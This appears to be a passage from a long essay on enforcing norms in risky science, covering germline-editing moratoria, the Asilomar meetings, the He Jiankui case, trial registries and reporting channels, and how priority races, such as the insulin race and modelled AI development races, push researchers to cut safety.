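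Baltimore complained that the dispute was about semantics, since neither side wanted a clinic to start editing embryos soon, and Lander also found the argument over the word "moratorium" boring. But under a fixed moratorium, anyone who started a pregnancy with an edited embryo within five years would break the rule whatever their reasons, while a pathway would let them argue that their reasons were good enough. The moratorium would also have moved the decision from scientific committees to governments.

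Neither approach had strong enforcement. Lander admitted that there was no legal way to jail a country for breaking its pledge and proposed instead to "enforce by international opprobrium". Kim's objection is strong here because, in the terms of the compliance inequality, disapproval raises L, the loss from being caught, by much less than a prison sentence does.

Governments did not take up the proposal, and the academies continued to develop their pathway to clinical use. In September 2020 an international commission convened by the American academies and the Royal Society published *Heritable Human Genome Editing*. It recommended that nobody start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without introducing unwanted ones. It also described a narrow first use, for serious single-gene diseases in couples who otherwise had little or no chance of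 having an unaffected child. A third summit, in London in March 2023, ended with a statement that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field, asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Most of their members want to treat living patients without changing what those patients' children inherit, so a ban would restrict little of their work, while another scandal over edited babies could hurt them badly. Wei Wensheng, a CRISPR researcher in Beijing, had given a similar reason for signing the 2019 call. The three groups were therefore mostly asking other people to hold back, although their self-interest does not make the request less sensible.

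### Who chooses the question

According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three ways people remember Asilomar. Some see it as a model of responsible self-governance, others as a needless interruption of science, and still others as an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha developed a version of the third view in *CRISPR Democracy*, the 2015 essay that faulted Asilomar for reducing restraint to technically defined risks. They argue, roughly, that whoever frames a question limits the possible answers, and that experts in a technique tend to frame it as a problem of safety because they know how to assess safety. In their view, questions about who should own the technique, or whether people want it at all, then have to wait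 until it works and many careers depend on it. By then the public can do little more than react. Hurlbut adds that scientists who follow the Asilomar model also claim the right to say when a technology is close enough to be worth discussing.

The record of 1975 gives this argument considerable support. Matthew Cobb, a biologist and historian who attended the anniversary meeting, thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a get-rich-quick scheme if participants had known about the Stanford patent application. Cobb (2025) adds in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation, though affable in person, were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. The scientists also said little about deliberately releasing engineered organisms. About a decade later, companies were testing modified crops in fields, and these became the most bitterly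 disputed use of the technology in Europe.

The critique fits the germline summits even better. In 2015 the organisers made societal consensus a condition of clinical use. Within three years two expert committees had dropped that condition, though nobody had tried to find out whether such a consensus existed.

Defenders of Asilomar reply that narrowing the question made agreement possible. Cobb, who sympathises with many of the critics, observes that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could settle. Peterson explains that the leaders steered wider issues to other forums because they feared a deadlock would leave the matter to Congress, or to agencies that might impose sweeping restrictions and be slow to lift them. The leaders were acting partly out of self-interest, but the rules also cost the scientists money. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars adapting his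 laboratory and would have had to spend more.

This reply works for laboratory safety. If a weakened strain of bacteria cannot survive outside the laboratory, people who disagree about patents or the sanctity of nature can still agree that the strain is safer. It works much less well for germline editing, where most of the dispute would remain even if the method were perfectly safe. Berg himself doubted in a 2008 essay that anyone could repeat his model, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, which notes that public interest groups took no part in the original conference.

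In 2018, Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory as an alternative. It would collect views on gene editing from many countries and traditions before anyone tried to write a rule. This might well improve legitimacy, but the observatory would have no more power than a summit to stop a determined scientist, and it would take longer to produce anything a funder or government could adopt.

### Asilomar again, in 2025

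The fiftieth anniversary meeting was close to a test of the defenders' reply. Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought some 300 people to Asilomar in February 2025, about twice as many as in 1975. A fifth were younger researchers. The participants included scientists from China and the global South, Indigenous people, activists, social scientists and artists. The organisers chose five broad themes, ranging from biological weapons to the economics of biotechnology.

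The participants soon found that they could not agree on a single statement, or even on one for each theme. Instead, small groups drafted separate documents, which the organisers called "entreaties" so that people could sign without accepting every word. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, drafting and endorsement took three months, and an entreaty needed support from at least 10 percent of attendees, or about 30 people.

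The threshold for passing an entreaty was so low that one could succeed even if nine in ten attendees declined to endorse it, and two contradictory entreaties could both pass. The vote rejected few drafts. Cobb counted nearly 30, of which 27 passed. Two of the 27 dealt with using genetic engineering in conservation, including efforts to bring back extinct animals, and both only set out the arguments on each side.

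The agenda was wide, but the participants barely discussed gain-of-function research, which the organisers had raised explicitly, and did not debate gene drives or human embryo editing at all. Cobb suggests that discussions sometimes have their own logic. Participants who are allowed to choose the questions may avoid the hardest ones.

*Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an August 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public, compares the two meetings using a distinction from the philosophy of language. The scientists of 1975 made a promise, which binds the speaker, while the signatories of 2025 made requests for others to act. NIH could turn the promise into a rule because it contained definite commitments, but a request gives a regulator little to ratify. The contrast is slightly too neat, since some requests are detailed enough for a government to use. It does fit the germline statements, because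 most of the scientists who wrote them had no plans to edit a baby and so had little to promise.

The 2025 meeting was fairer to people the 1975 meeting had left out, and the post's author credits it with accepting disagreement instead of hiding it. But no agency was waiting to adopt the results. As an example of what can happen without one, a working group on artificial intelligence discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had deliberately left out the sequences of viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put them back and posted the altered model online. The signatories of the entreaty on AI proposed graded levels of access to data, inspired by the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 meeting. Those biosafety levels had worked because NIH could withhold money from a laboratory that ignored them, but the signatories had no similar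 way to enforce theirs.

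## Registries, reporting channels and the detection of rule-breakers

People can enforce a norm only against breaches they know about. Registries and reporting channels could reveal a breach in time to stop it. In a registry, researchers list their experiments before starting them, so that others can see what they plan. A reporting channel lets someone who learns of a forbidden experiment report it, ideally with some protection against retaliation.

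A registry works best when a researcher wrongly believes her plan is acceptable, because colleagues can read the entry and object. Someone who wants to hide an experiment will not register it. A reporting channel can expose hidden work, but only if somebody knows about the work, recognises it as a breach and is willing to report it. This makes the channel little use against a lone researcher or a loyal team.

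He Jiankui's experiment is the best test of both, because he hid it from the public but told dozens of people.

### The experiment

In *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, the journalist Jon Cohen (2019) traces how He Jiankui came to do it. He grew up in a farming family in Hunan province, took a doctorate under the biophysicist Michael Deem at Rice University in Houston, and then worked at Stanford for Stephen Quake, an expert on DNA sequencing. In 2012 he set up a laboratory at the new Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He also launched a sequencing company, Direct Genomics, with a reported $6 million from a city programme that lured researchers home. Many of the people he later confided in were advisers to the company.

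He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Since sperm washing already kept the fathers' virus from the children, his stated aim was to protect them later in life. He looked for couples who had suffered discrimination over HIV and who wanted to spare their children from it. Chinese investigators later said he had acted for personal fame and gain. He may well have had both motives. In his application for ethics approval, he compared the project to in vitro fertilisation, which had won a Nobel Prize, and in August 2017 he asked a consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism".

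He submitted that application to a Shenzhen hospital, HarMoniCare, in March 2017. Five weeks earlier he had told a meeting in California that creating edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible. Seven members of the hospital's ethics committee appeared to have signed the form, including the chairman, a former director of Direct Genomics. After the scandal broke, the hospital denied that the committee had met and said it suspected forgery. In 2019 Cohen found no published proof of forgery, but The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020) reports that He later pleaded guilty to forging ethics documents.

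A Beijing AIDS group helped He Jiankui recruit couples. On 10 June 2017 he and a colleague spent about 50 minutes taking two couples through the consent forms, and eight couples eventually enrolled. According to a Stanford Law School account, a woman received two edited embryos in late March or early April 2018, after one failed attempt. She gave birth to twin girls that October. According to He's own data, one of the girls still had a working copy of the gene and so would not be protected.

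### How a registry gave him away

He Jiankui planned to announce the births a month or two after the Hong Kong summit, with a paper in a leading journal. But *Nature* required authors to register any human trial before submitting a manuscript. On 8 November 2018, weeks after the births, he posted a description of the trial on a Chinese register, and by about 19 November he had submitted his paper to *Nature*. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the entry and broke the story on 25 November, according to the magazine's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

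*Nature* at first thought the paper worth reviewing but cancelled the review the next day, reportedly because He's university had disowned the work. His team then approached bioRxiv, whose editors asked for 48 hours to decide and never heard back. The medical journal *JAMA* sent the manuscript to 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. One of them, George Church, said *JAMA* rejected the paper in January.

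A registry therefore exposed He only after the births, because the rule allowed him to register late. Since 2005, a committee of medical editors to which *JAMA* belongs has asked researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. If the Chinese register had refused late entries and every leading journal had insisted on early registration, He would have had to choose in 2017 between revealing his plan and giving up on publishing in a leading journal.

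### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, who handled He's public relations, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. They included scientists, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Cohen and MIT Technology Review describe how some of them responded:

| Who | When they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford | Early on | Says he advised against it, then urged proper ethics approval; congratulated He on the pregnancy |
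| Rudolf Jaenisch, MIT | Before the pregnancies | Told him the idea "was nuts" |
| William Efcavitch, company adviser | Early on | Warned him about the risk to his career |
| Steve Lombardi, consultant | August 2017 | Urged him to deal with the ethics, and approached possible investors |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | By January 2018 | Tried to slow him down and dissuade him |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | January 2018 | Objected for at least half an hour and assumed he had dissuaded him |
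| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and company adviser | By April 2018 | Objected in writing and asked to hear no more |
| Pei Duanqing, an organiser of the Hong Kong summit | A few months before the summit, according to two unnamed sources | Strongly criticised it, according to the same sources; declined to comment |

Deem was more closely involved. He attended the first consent meeting, and STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In 'CRISPR Babies' Project* (2019) reported that the manuscript sent to *Nature* listed him as senior author. His lawyers said he had not met the parents of the edited children.

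Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the 60 alerted a regulator. Several knew before the transfer that led to the twins, so a report could have come in time to prevent that pregnancy. By April it was too late to do so, but perhaps not too late to prevent the pregnancy with a third edited child, which had begun by November.

He Jiankui chose whom to tell, so the chances that each person would report him were not independent. He kept detailed records of who supported him, and Jaenisch, who did not, heard nothing more. If 60 people had each independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting him, the probability that at least one would do so would have been 95 percent. Even at 1 percent each, it would have been 45 percent.

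Most of those who disapproved of He Jiankui's plan raised their objections with him directly, as Robert Pollack had done when he telephoned Paul Berg in 1971. Pollack's call worked because Berg was willing to ask whether his experiment was dangerous. Shao reports in *Stanford professor denies involvement in assisting postdoc in gene-editing babies* that Hurlbut doubted anyone could have changed He's mind. Quake asked what a person in his position was supposed to do, and thought he should encourage He to do the research properly. Porteus had also heard that an ethics panel had approved the plan, and had no easy way to check.

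No rule clearly required a scientist in California to report one in Shenzhen, and no international body existed to receive such a report. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, did not think the three Stanford researchers had done anything wrong. But he wished that each had done more and that science had given them a framework for doing so, according to Scientific American's *Stanford Clears Three Faculty Members of “CRISPR Babies” Involvement*.

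Church, by contrast, finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government, with its surveillance, did not know about the experiment. If he is right, the authorities let it continue, and a reporting channel would have changed little. An early item in state media did hail the births as a national success before it was deleted. But that is equally consistent with an editor not yet having heard the official line, and one politician knowing about the experiment would not mean that the government as a whole knew.

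In the compliance inequality, p has to mean the chance that someone able and willing to act finds out in time. That chance was low in He Jiankui's case, although the chance of eventual discovery was close to 1 because he meant to announce the births himself. He seems to have mainly misjudged L, the loss that would follow. He told the summit's organisers that he had complied with all the criteria in the 2017 American report, and one of them, Jennifer Doudna, thought the criticism surprised him. An early report might therefore have stopped the experiment, even though the prospect of one might not have deterred him.

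### Inquiries and punishment

Stanford asked a faculty member and an outside investigator to review its researchers' conduct. According to Stanford University's *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019), the reviewers found that the researchers had not taken part in He's work. Emails published a day earlier showed that He had sent Quake occasional updates, including news of the birth, The Stanford Daily reported. Stanford released no details of its review.

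Rice said it had "no knowledge of this work" and opened a full investigation of Deem, according to CNN (2018). Rice does not appear to have published a result. Deem left the university in the summer of 2020. In 2022 STAT reported that he had regularly received data on the trial's subjects, which he denied through his lawyers (The Scientist's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*). Neither university has given other scientists much guidance on what to do if a former student confides a similar plan.

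He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial health authorities found that he had broken national rules against editing embryos for reproduction. On 30 December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and convicted two colleagues. The Center for Genetics and Society puts his fine at three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. He left prison in 2022 and opened a laboratory in Beijing to work on gene therapies for rare diseases. In 2023 he proposed new research on editing embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease, starting with mice and with human embryos that could not develop.

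### The WHO's two remedies

The WHO set up an expert committee within weeks of the scandal and opened a pilot registry in August 2019. The registry collects entries on human genome editing from existing registers of clinical trials. According to WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, the committee regards failure to register as a "fundamental violation" of responsible science, but that label carries no penalty. MIT Technology Review reported that an expert panel also proposed in 2019 that journals refuse papers from unregistered projects. Such a rule would give the registry some force, at least over people who want to publish.

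In 2021 the committee made fuller recommendations in WHO's *Human Genome Editing: Recommendations*. It said that a trial should have approval from an appropriate ethics committee before it enters the registry, and that a small group of experts should monitor the entries and flag any that cause concern. This matters because some stem-cell clinics had registered worthless treatments to make them look legitimate to desperate patients. The committee also recommended a second registry for laboratory research on embryos, which clinical trial registries don't cover.

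The committee found no global mechanism for reporting suspect experiments and asked the WHO to lead in creating one. It would take reports in confidence, investigate them transparently, and protect the people who made them. At first, the WHO would receive the reports and pass them to whichever regulator, academy, journal or funder was best placed to act. But the committee acknowledged that there was little appetite for new mechanisms, partly because of a lack of money.

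Progress since then looks slow. The WHO's page on the registry still describes a pilot phase, with embryo research left for a second phase, and gives no count of registered trials. The WHO does not appear to have opened the reporting channel, so there are no figures on reports received either.

The committee conceded that publishing details of every study would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021). But visibility can stop a researcher who is open about a plan. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos. The WHO's director-general called on regulators everywhere to refuse such requests, and Russia's health ministry said it would not approve the work.

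A registry can also help detect hidden experiments if it is paired with a reporting channel. Once all honest researchers register, a missing entry is a warning sign. Porteus could then have looked for He Jiankui's trial in January 2018 and reported that it wasn't there, without judging the ethics himself. This works only if the registry checks approvals with the hospital, since a forged form would otherwise make the trial look legitimate.

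### A registered trial with a hidden death

A more recent case in Shanghai shows that a patient's death can stay hidden even when a trial is registered. In March 2025 doctors at Xinhua Hospital infused a gene-editing treatment into the spinal fluid of a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder. She died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. The treatment would not have altered her children's genes, so it did not break the germline norm. Borrell (2026) revealed the death in *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy*, sixteen months after the treatment, with help from the girl's parents, who had paid for part of the treatment.

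The trial was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register, and the hospital's ethics committee had approved it, but nobody had updated the entry for more than a year. According to KEYT, the committee concluded that the death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but the penalties were minor and neither the doctors nor their institutions told the public. In February 2026 the team published its animal studies in *Nature* without mentioning the girl. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the journal and the university announced investigations only after the press reports.

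The lead scientist was one of more than 100 Chinese researchers who signed a condemnation of He's experiment in 2018, according to the Chinese science outlet Guokr (*一个6岁女孩的悲剧，和一篇删掉了她的《自然》论文*, 2026). Signing a statement against someone else's breach is evidently a poor predictor of how a researcher will run a trial.

In November 2026 a city task force found that the researchers had not flagged warning signs in their monkey study and that the ethics committee had approved the trial on insufficient safety evidence. The authorities fired the two scientists who led the study and barred them from government research projects for five years, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). By then, two more deaths in Chinese trials had become public. The journalist Jane Qiu reports in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech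 Industry* (2026) that one of them went undisclosed for about 15 months. Several researchers told her that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose harm to patients.

China has responded to such scandals mostly with tougher rules. Implanting an edited human embryo has been a crime there since 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Rules that took effect in May 2026 limit trials of new biomedical treatments to top-tier hospitals and increase the penalties for violations. These measures raise L, but the Shanghai case was a failure of detection, which the city's new inspections address more directly. Doctors at major hospitals can still test some new therapies after local review alone, so the people best placed to notice a problem often work for the hospital that would be harmed if it became public.

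### A registry for gene drives

A gene-drive registry could do more good before anything goes wrong, by giving outsiders the early notice Esvelt wanted while a project is still easy to change. It might also have put the first two groups in touch sooner, and Esvelt's group could then have suggested molecular containment for the fruit-fly drive.

Researchers fear losing priority and patents, so a registry could keep entries sealed until publication and use each entry's date to settle who had the idea first. But the public and other laboratories can't comment on entries they can't see. As a compromise, the registry could publish the species, the type of drive and the containment immediately and keep the exact design private.

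Some in the field doubt that it needs more transparency rules. A registry would add little for field trials, which already need government permission. It would add more for early laboratory work, which outsiders cannot see, but only if researchers recognised that their work belonged on it. Gantz and Bier, who wanted a laboratory tool, might not have thought to register their fruit-fly gene drive.

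### False alarms and frightened witnesses

Reporting channels have a different problem, which is that false reports can outnumber true ones when breaches are rare. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 laboratories break a norm, that each breach has a 50 percent chance of being reported, and that 1 percent of honest laboratories are also reported, through misunderstanding or a rival's malice. The channel then receives about eleven reports, of which only one is true. Publishing them all would damage ten innocent laboratories, so someone has to check them in private first.

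But private handling makes it easier to bury a true report. The Shanghai hospital's ethics committee knew how the girl had died, but the public did not find out for more than a year. People should therefore be able to report to a body outside the institution, and that body could publish how many reports it received and what became of them without naming anyone.

Patients' need for privacy can also give a researcher an excuse for his own secrecy. The couples in He's trial had good reason to hide that the husbands had HIV. A registry can avoid most of this problem by listing the procedure and the hospital but nothing about the patients.

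The people who know most about rule-breaking tend to risk the most by reporting it. Quake and Mello had secure careers, but a junior member of He's laboratory depended on him for a job. The founder of a Chinese rare-disease group told Qiu about other unreported deaths only on condition of anonymity, because she feared political repercussions. The WHO committee recommended protection for people like her, but the WHO cannot stop an employer from dismissing someone or a government from punishing them. Only national law can do that, and it is likely to be weakest in countries where the authorities do not want to hear such reports.

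## Races for priority and prestige

Gene drive researchers are wary of registries partly because a rival could read an entry and publish first. The same worry gives scientists a reason to hurry past safety rules. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton traced this worry to the way science treats property. Anyone may use a published result without paying, so in Merton's view the scientist who publishes it keeps only one property right, "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the work (quoted in Hill and Stein, 2025, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*).

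Most of that recognition goes to whoever reports first. This is partly sensible, because a second report usually adds less, and the scientists who wrote it can't easily prove that they would have succeeded without reading the first. The custom also gets results into print quickly. But Merton later collected 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, so scientists have good reason to fear coming second.

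A scientist who spends a month following a safety rule may lose a discovery if a rival is three weeks behind, but she loses little if she has no competitors. B, the benefit of breaking a norm, therefore depends on how close the rivals are as well as on how tedious the rule is. It is especially high for a scientific first, which is what He Jiankui wanted.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two equally good laboratories compete for a prize worth 10, and the winner takes all of it. If both are careful, each has an even chance and expects 5. A hasty laboratory beats a careful one four times in five, so it expects 8 and its rival 2. If both are hasty, each expects 5 again. Haste also carries an expected penalty x. One laboratory's prospects are then:

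| Its own choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 2 |
| Hasty | 8 − x | 5 − x |

Whatever the rival does, a scientist gains 3 − x by choosing haste, so haste is the better choice as long as x is below 3. In the compliance inequality, x is p × L and 3 is B. With a detection probability of 0.2, the loss would have to exceed 15 to make haste the worse choice.

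A weak penalty leaves both laboratories worse off than no penalty. At x = 2, both still choose haste and each expects 3, whereas each would expect 5 if both were careful. With no penalty, each expects 5 whether both are careful or both are hasty, and other people bear any harm from the haste.

### More rivals and more information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a richer version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They modeled teams building advanced AI, but the reasoning applies to other dangerous races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model in which each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

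Suppose losing is as bad as a disaster and teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the weaker one drops all its precautions to catch up, and the stronger one can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. That lead averages one third, so the risk of disaster is 67 percent. With five teams, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an average of only one sixth, and the risk rises to 83 percent.

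If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each does best to choose a safety level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams, so the risk is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Besides more rivals, more information also increases the risk, because a leading team that knows the race is close takes fewer precautions. The risk is lower if the teams care less about losing.

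*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build general AI in which the risk of catastrophe does not slow the teams down, however large the catastrophe. A team loses a lot by coming second, and if it waited, it would still suffer any catastrophe a rival caused. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that unsafe developers bear the risk themselves, so the danger works like the penalty x. Recombinant DNA research fell between these two cases, since an escaped germ would probably have infected laboratory workers first but could have spread to everyone.

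*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The two-laboratory table leaves this out because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If each laboratory could see and match the other's precautions, they would in effect be choosing between 5 each for care and 5 − x each for haste, and any penalty above zero would make care the better choice. So it helps if rivals can see each other's precautions, though seeing each other's progress may hurt. This is another reason for a gene-drive registry to publish containment plans but keep designs private.

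### The race to make insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and several groups wanted to make the human hormone in bacteria instead. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and the molecular biologist Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard. Genentech, which Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson had founded in 1976, joined the race with its own scientists and outside chemists.

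The UCSF team began with the rat gene, which it put into pBR322, a convenient new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory at the same university, in early 1977. For this work the NIH Guidelines allowed only plasmids that NIH had certified. NIH's advisory committee had approved pBR322, but NIH did not certify it until July, and the scientists later said they had confused approval with certification. They destroyed the clones, repeated the work with an older plasmid that NIH certified in April, and announced their success in May. Their paper, *Rat Insulin Genes* (1977), appeared in *Science* in June.

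*Science*'s reporters heard rumours of the breach and published the story at the end of September. Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977) followed on 1 October. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that other scientists were questioning how the team had finished so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. It also noted that the forbidden experiment had created no hazard. But after destroying the clones, the team still had the knowledge it had gained by making them, which may partly explain why it worked so quickly the second time.

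The scientists' penalty was small compared with what they stood to gain. They had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee, but NIH does not appear to have cut their grants, although it did cut Martin Cline's a few years later. They also kept the credit for the rat gene. In a patent case in the 1990s, a trial judge found that the university had misled the patent office about which plasmid it had used. An appeals court overturned the misconduct finding in 1997 because breaking the NIH Guidelines had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent.

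Following the rules set Gilbert's group back considerably. The Cambridge moratorium had delayed some of its work, and cloning the human gene required P4 containment, the highest level, which Harvard did not have. In September 1978 the team flew to Porton Down, a British government centre for defence against germ warfare, a trip Stephen Hall describes in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). After weeks of showers, protective clothing and awkward procedures, the scientists found that they had cloned the rat gene again, because rat DNA had contaminated their human material. The rules did not cause the contamination, but a team working at home could have tried again much sooner.

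That same month, Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin. Its collaborators at the City of Hope, a research hospital near Los Angeles, had built the genes chemically. Insulin consists of two chains, with 21 and 30 amino acids, and each amino acid takes three letters of DNA, so they needed only 153 letters plus some signals for the bacteria. The scientists produced the chains in separate bacteria and then joined them. The P4 requirement covered DNA from human cells but not DNA that chemists had made. As a private company, Genentech was also free of NIH's funding conditions.

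Genentech's redesign exploited a gap in the Guidelines, but it also removed the main danger behind their strict rules on human DNA, because synthetic DNA could not carry hidden viruses. It did not address the separate worry that insulin-producing bacteria might settle in somebody's gut. Besides avoiding P4, another reason to choose synthesis was that it let the chemists design genes that bacteria could read easily.

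A strict rule can therefore push competing scientists towards a safer method, if one exists. Insulin was short enough for chemists to synthesize its gene from scratch in 1978, but human growth hormone has 191 amino acids, and in 1979 Genentech made its gene partly from copied human DNA. Without a workable redesign, a laboratory must either accept the burden of complying or break the rule. A funder could make compliance more attractive by punishing breaches more severely, or by paying for high-containment laboratories that scientists can use without travelling overseas.

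### What competition does to quality

Better statistical evidence comes from structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the protein to the resulting pattern. Nearly all publish their models in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each model's quality. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition leads to worse science.

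The researchers predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before anyone had solved it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were over 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them about two and a half months faster, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

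Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded consortia that aim to map as many proteins as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality fell much less steeply with a protein's importance in the consortia than in ordinary laboratories. The difference suggests that competition speeds up work on the promising structures by more than four months and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein think these are probably underestimates, because the consortia may care about priority too.

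They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that a rival was very unlikely expected to spend 17 months finishing a project, while those who imagined that one was very likely expected to spend 11. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six. Only about a tenth of the invited scientists replied, and they may not have liked to admit that they would skip checks. Still, a larger survey found that competition shortened projects in every field it covered, from ecology to optics.

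A crystallographer who publishes a rough model breaks no safety rule and endangers nobody, so these studies support only part of the race model. They show that competition makes scientists hurry and do less careful work, but not that it makes them ignore a norm that carries a penalty. The damage is also easier to repair than the escape of an organism, because scientists can redo rushed work. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per structure, redoing it has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which repeated structures count.

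### How much the loser loses

Hill and Stein's other study measured the effect of losing in 1,611 races in which rival teams had each submitted the same protein structure to the data bank before any of them could see another's result. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners. That left them 44 percent of the race's total citations, though scientists often speak as if the winner takes everything. Most of the loss came from appearing in less prestigious journals, and among papers in the same journal the gap was only 4 percent.

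Losing a race can have lasting effects. Scientists who lost one received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers who lost received 34 percent fewer. Reputation also affected how citations were divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one took 65 percent of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one took only 46 percent.

The researchers also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine a race and compared their answers with the record:

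| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after they submit a paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

The 21 percent figure probably understates what is at stake in a more famous race. The losing teams had already finished their work, and many published soon after the winner. Papers that appeared within about a month of the winner's lost no citations, but those delayed by eight months lost around 50 percent. Solving a typical protein structure also doesn't bring a patent on a major drug or a place in the history books.

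### Sharing the credit

Equal credit for first and second place would remove much of the reason to hurry. In the two-laboratory example, haste raises the chance of winning by 0.3 whatever the rival does, so it is worth 0.3 times the gap between first and second prize. If the winner takes all 10, haste is worth 3. If first place gets 5.6 and second gets 4.4, matching the 56-to-44 split in citations, haste is worth only 0.36, and a small penalty would deter it.

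But scientists act on the loss they expect, and a loss of 59 percent implies a split of about 71 to 29, which makes haste worth about 1.3. Telling scientists the true figures could therefore reduce the temptation to rush by roughly 70 percent, if they believed the figures. This would be easy to try, but it would do little in a race for a Nobel Prize, where scientists are right to think that second place is worth much less.

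Some journals have tried to share credit more evenly. In 2017 *eLife* restated its policy of not penalising a paper because a similar one had appeared a few weeks or months earlier, and in 2018 *PLOS Biology* formally agreed to consider such papers. These policies address the main source of the credit lost in a race, since journals account for most of it. But Hill and Stein found that the most prestigious journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper that had lost the race before it was submitted. Nobody seems to have tested whether the new policies make scientists work more carefully. Journals also can't divide a patent or a contract with a drug company, which were among the main prizes in the insulin race.

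Another remedy is to end the race early. Crystallographers once left a protein alone if another team had announced that it had crystals, and that team could then take its time over the model. This made sense because growing crystals was uncertain, so several attempts helped, while the later work mostly needed patience. According to Hill and Stein, the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

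For dangerous research, an exclusive claim could make matters worse if scientists have to do the dangerous step to earn it. The UCSF team broke the rules while cloning the gene, and a rival would also have had to clone it to stake a claim. A funder could avoid this by giving a temporary claim to the first team with an approved safety plan, though teams might then try to keep others out by filing plans for experiments they weren't ready to do.

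The consortia are the most direct evidence for a remedy, because they show how scientists work when their jobs depend less on publishing first. They did better work on important proteins and released their structures about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom waited to write a paper. But they mostly chose simpler and less popular proteins, so they seldom faced a determined rival. A funder could pay for dangerous research on similar terms, but that would not slow a competitor who was still racing for priority.

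## Moving research to more permissive countries

A scientist who finds a rule too slow or too strict can move the experiment to a country where the rule does not apply or nobody enforces it, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage.

A rough test for arbitrage is whether the researcher would have stayed home if the rules there had allowed the work. Ordinary collaboration does not meet this test. Virologists who study bats in southern China, for example, would go there whatever the rules at home, because the bats live there. People who never accepted a norm are not engaged in arbitrage either. The Soviet weapons programme did not move research to escape Berg's moratorium, and a Chinese AI developer that ignores an agreement among American companies is not evading it. A government usually has some power over its own researchers when they go abroad, but it can only try to persuade foreigners.

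### Which penalties follow a researcher abroad

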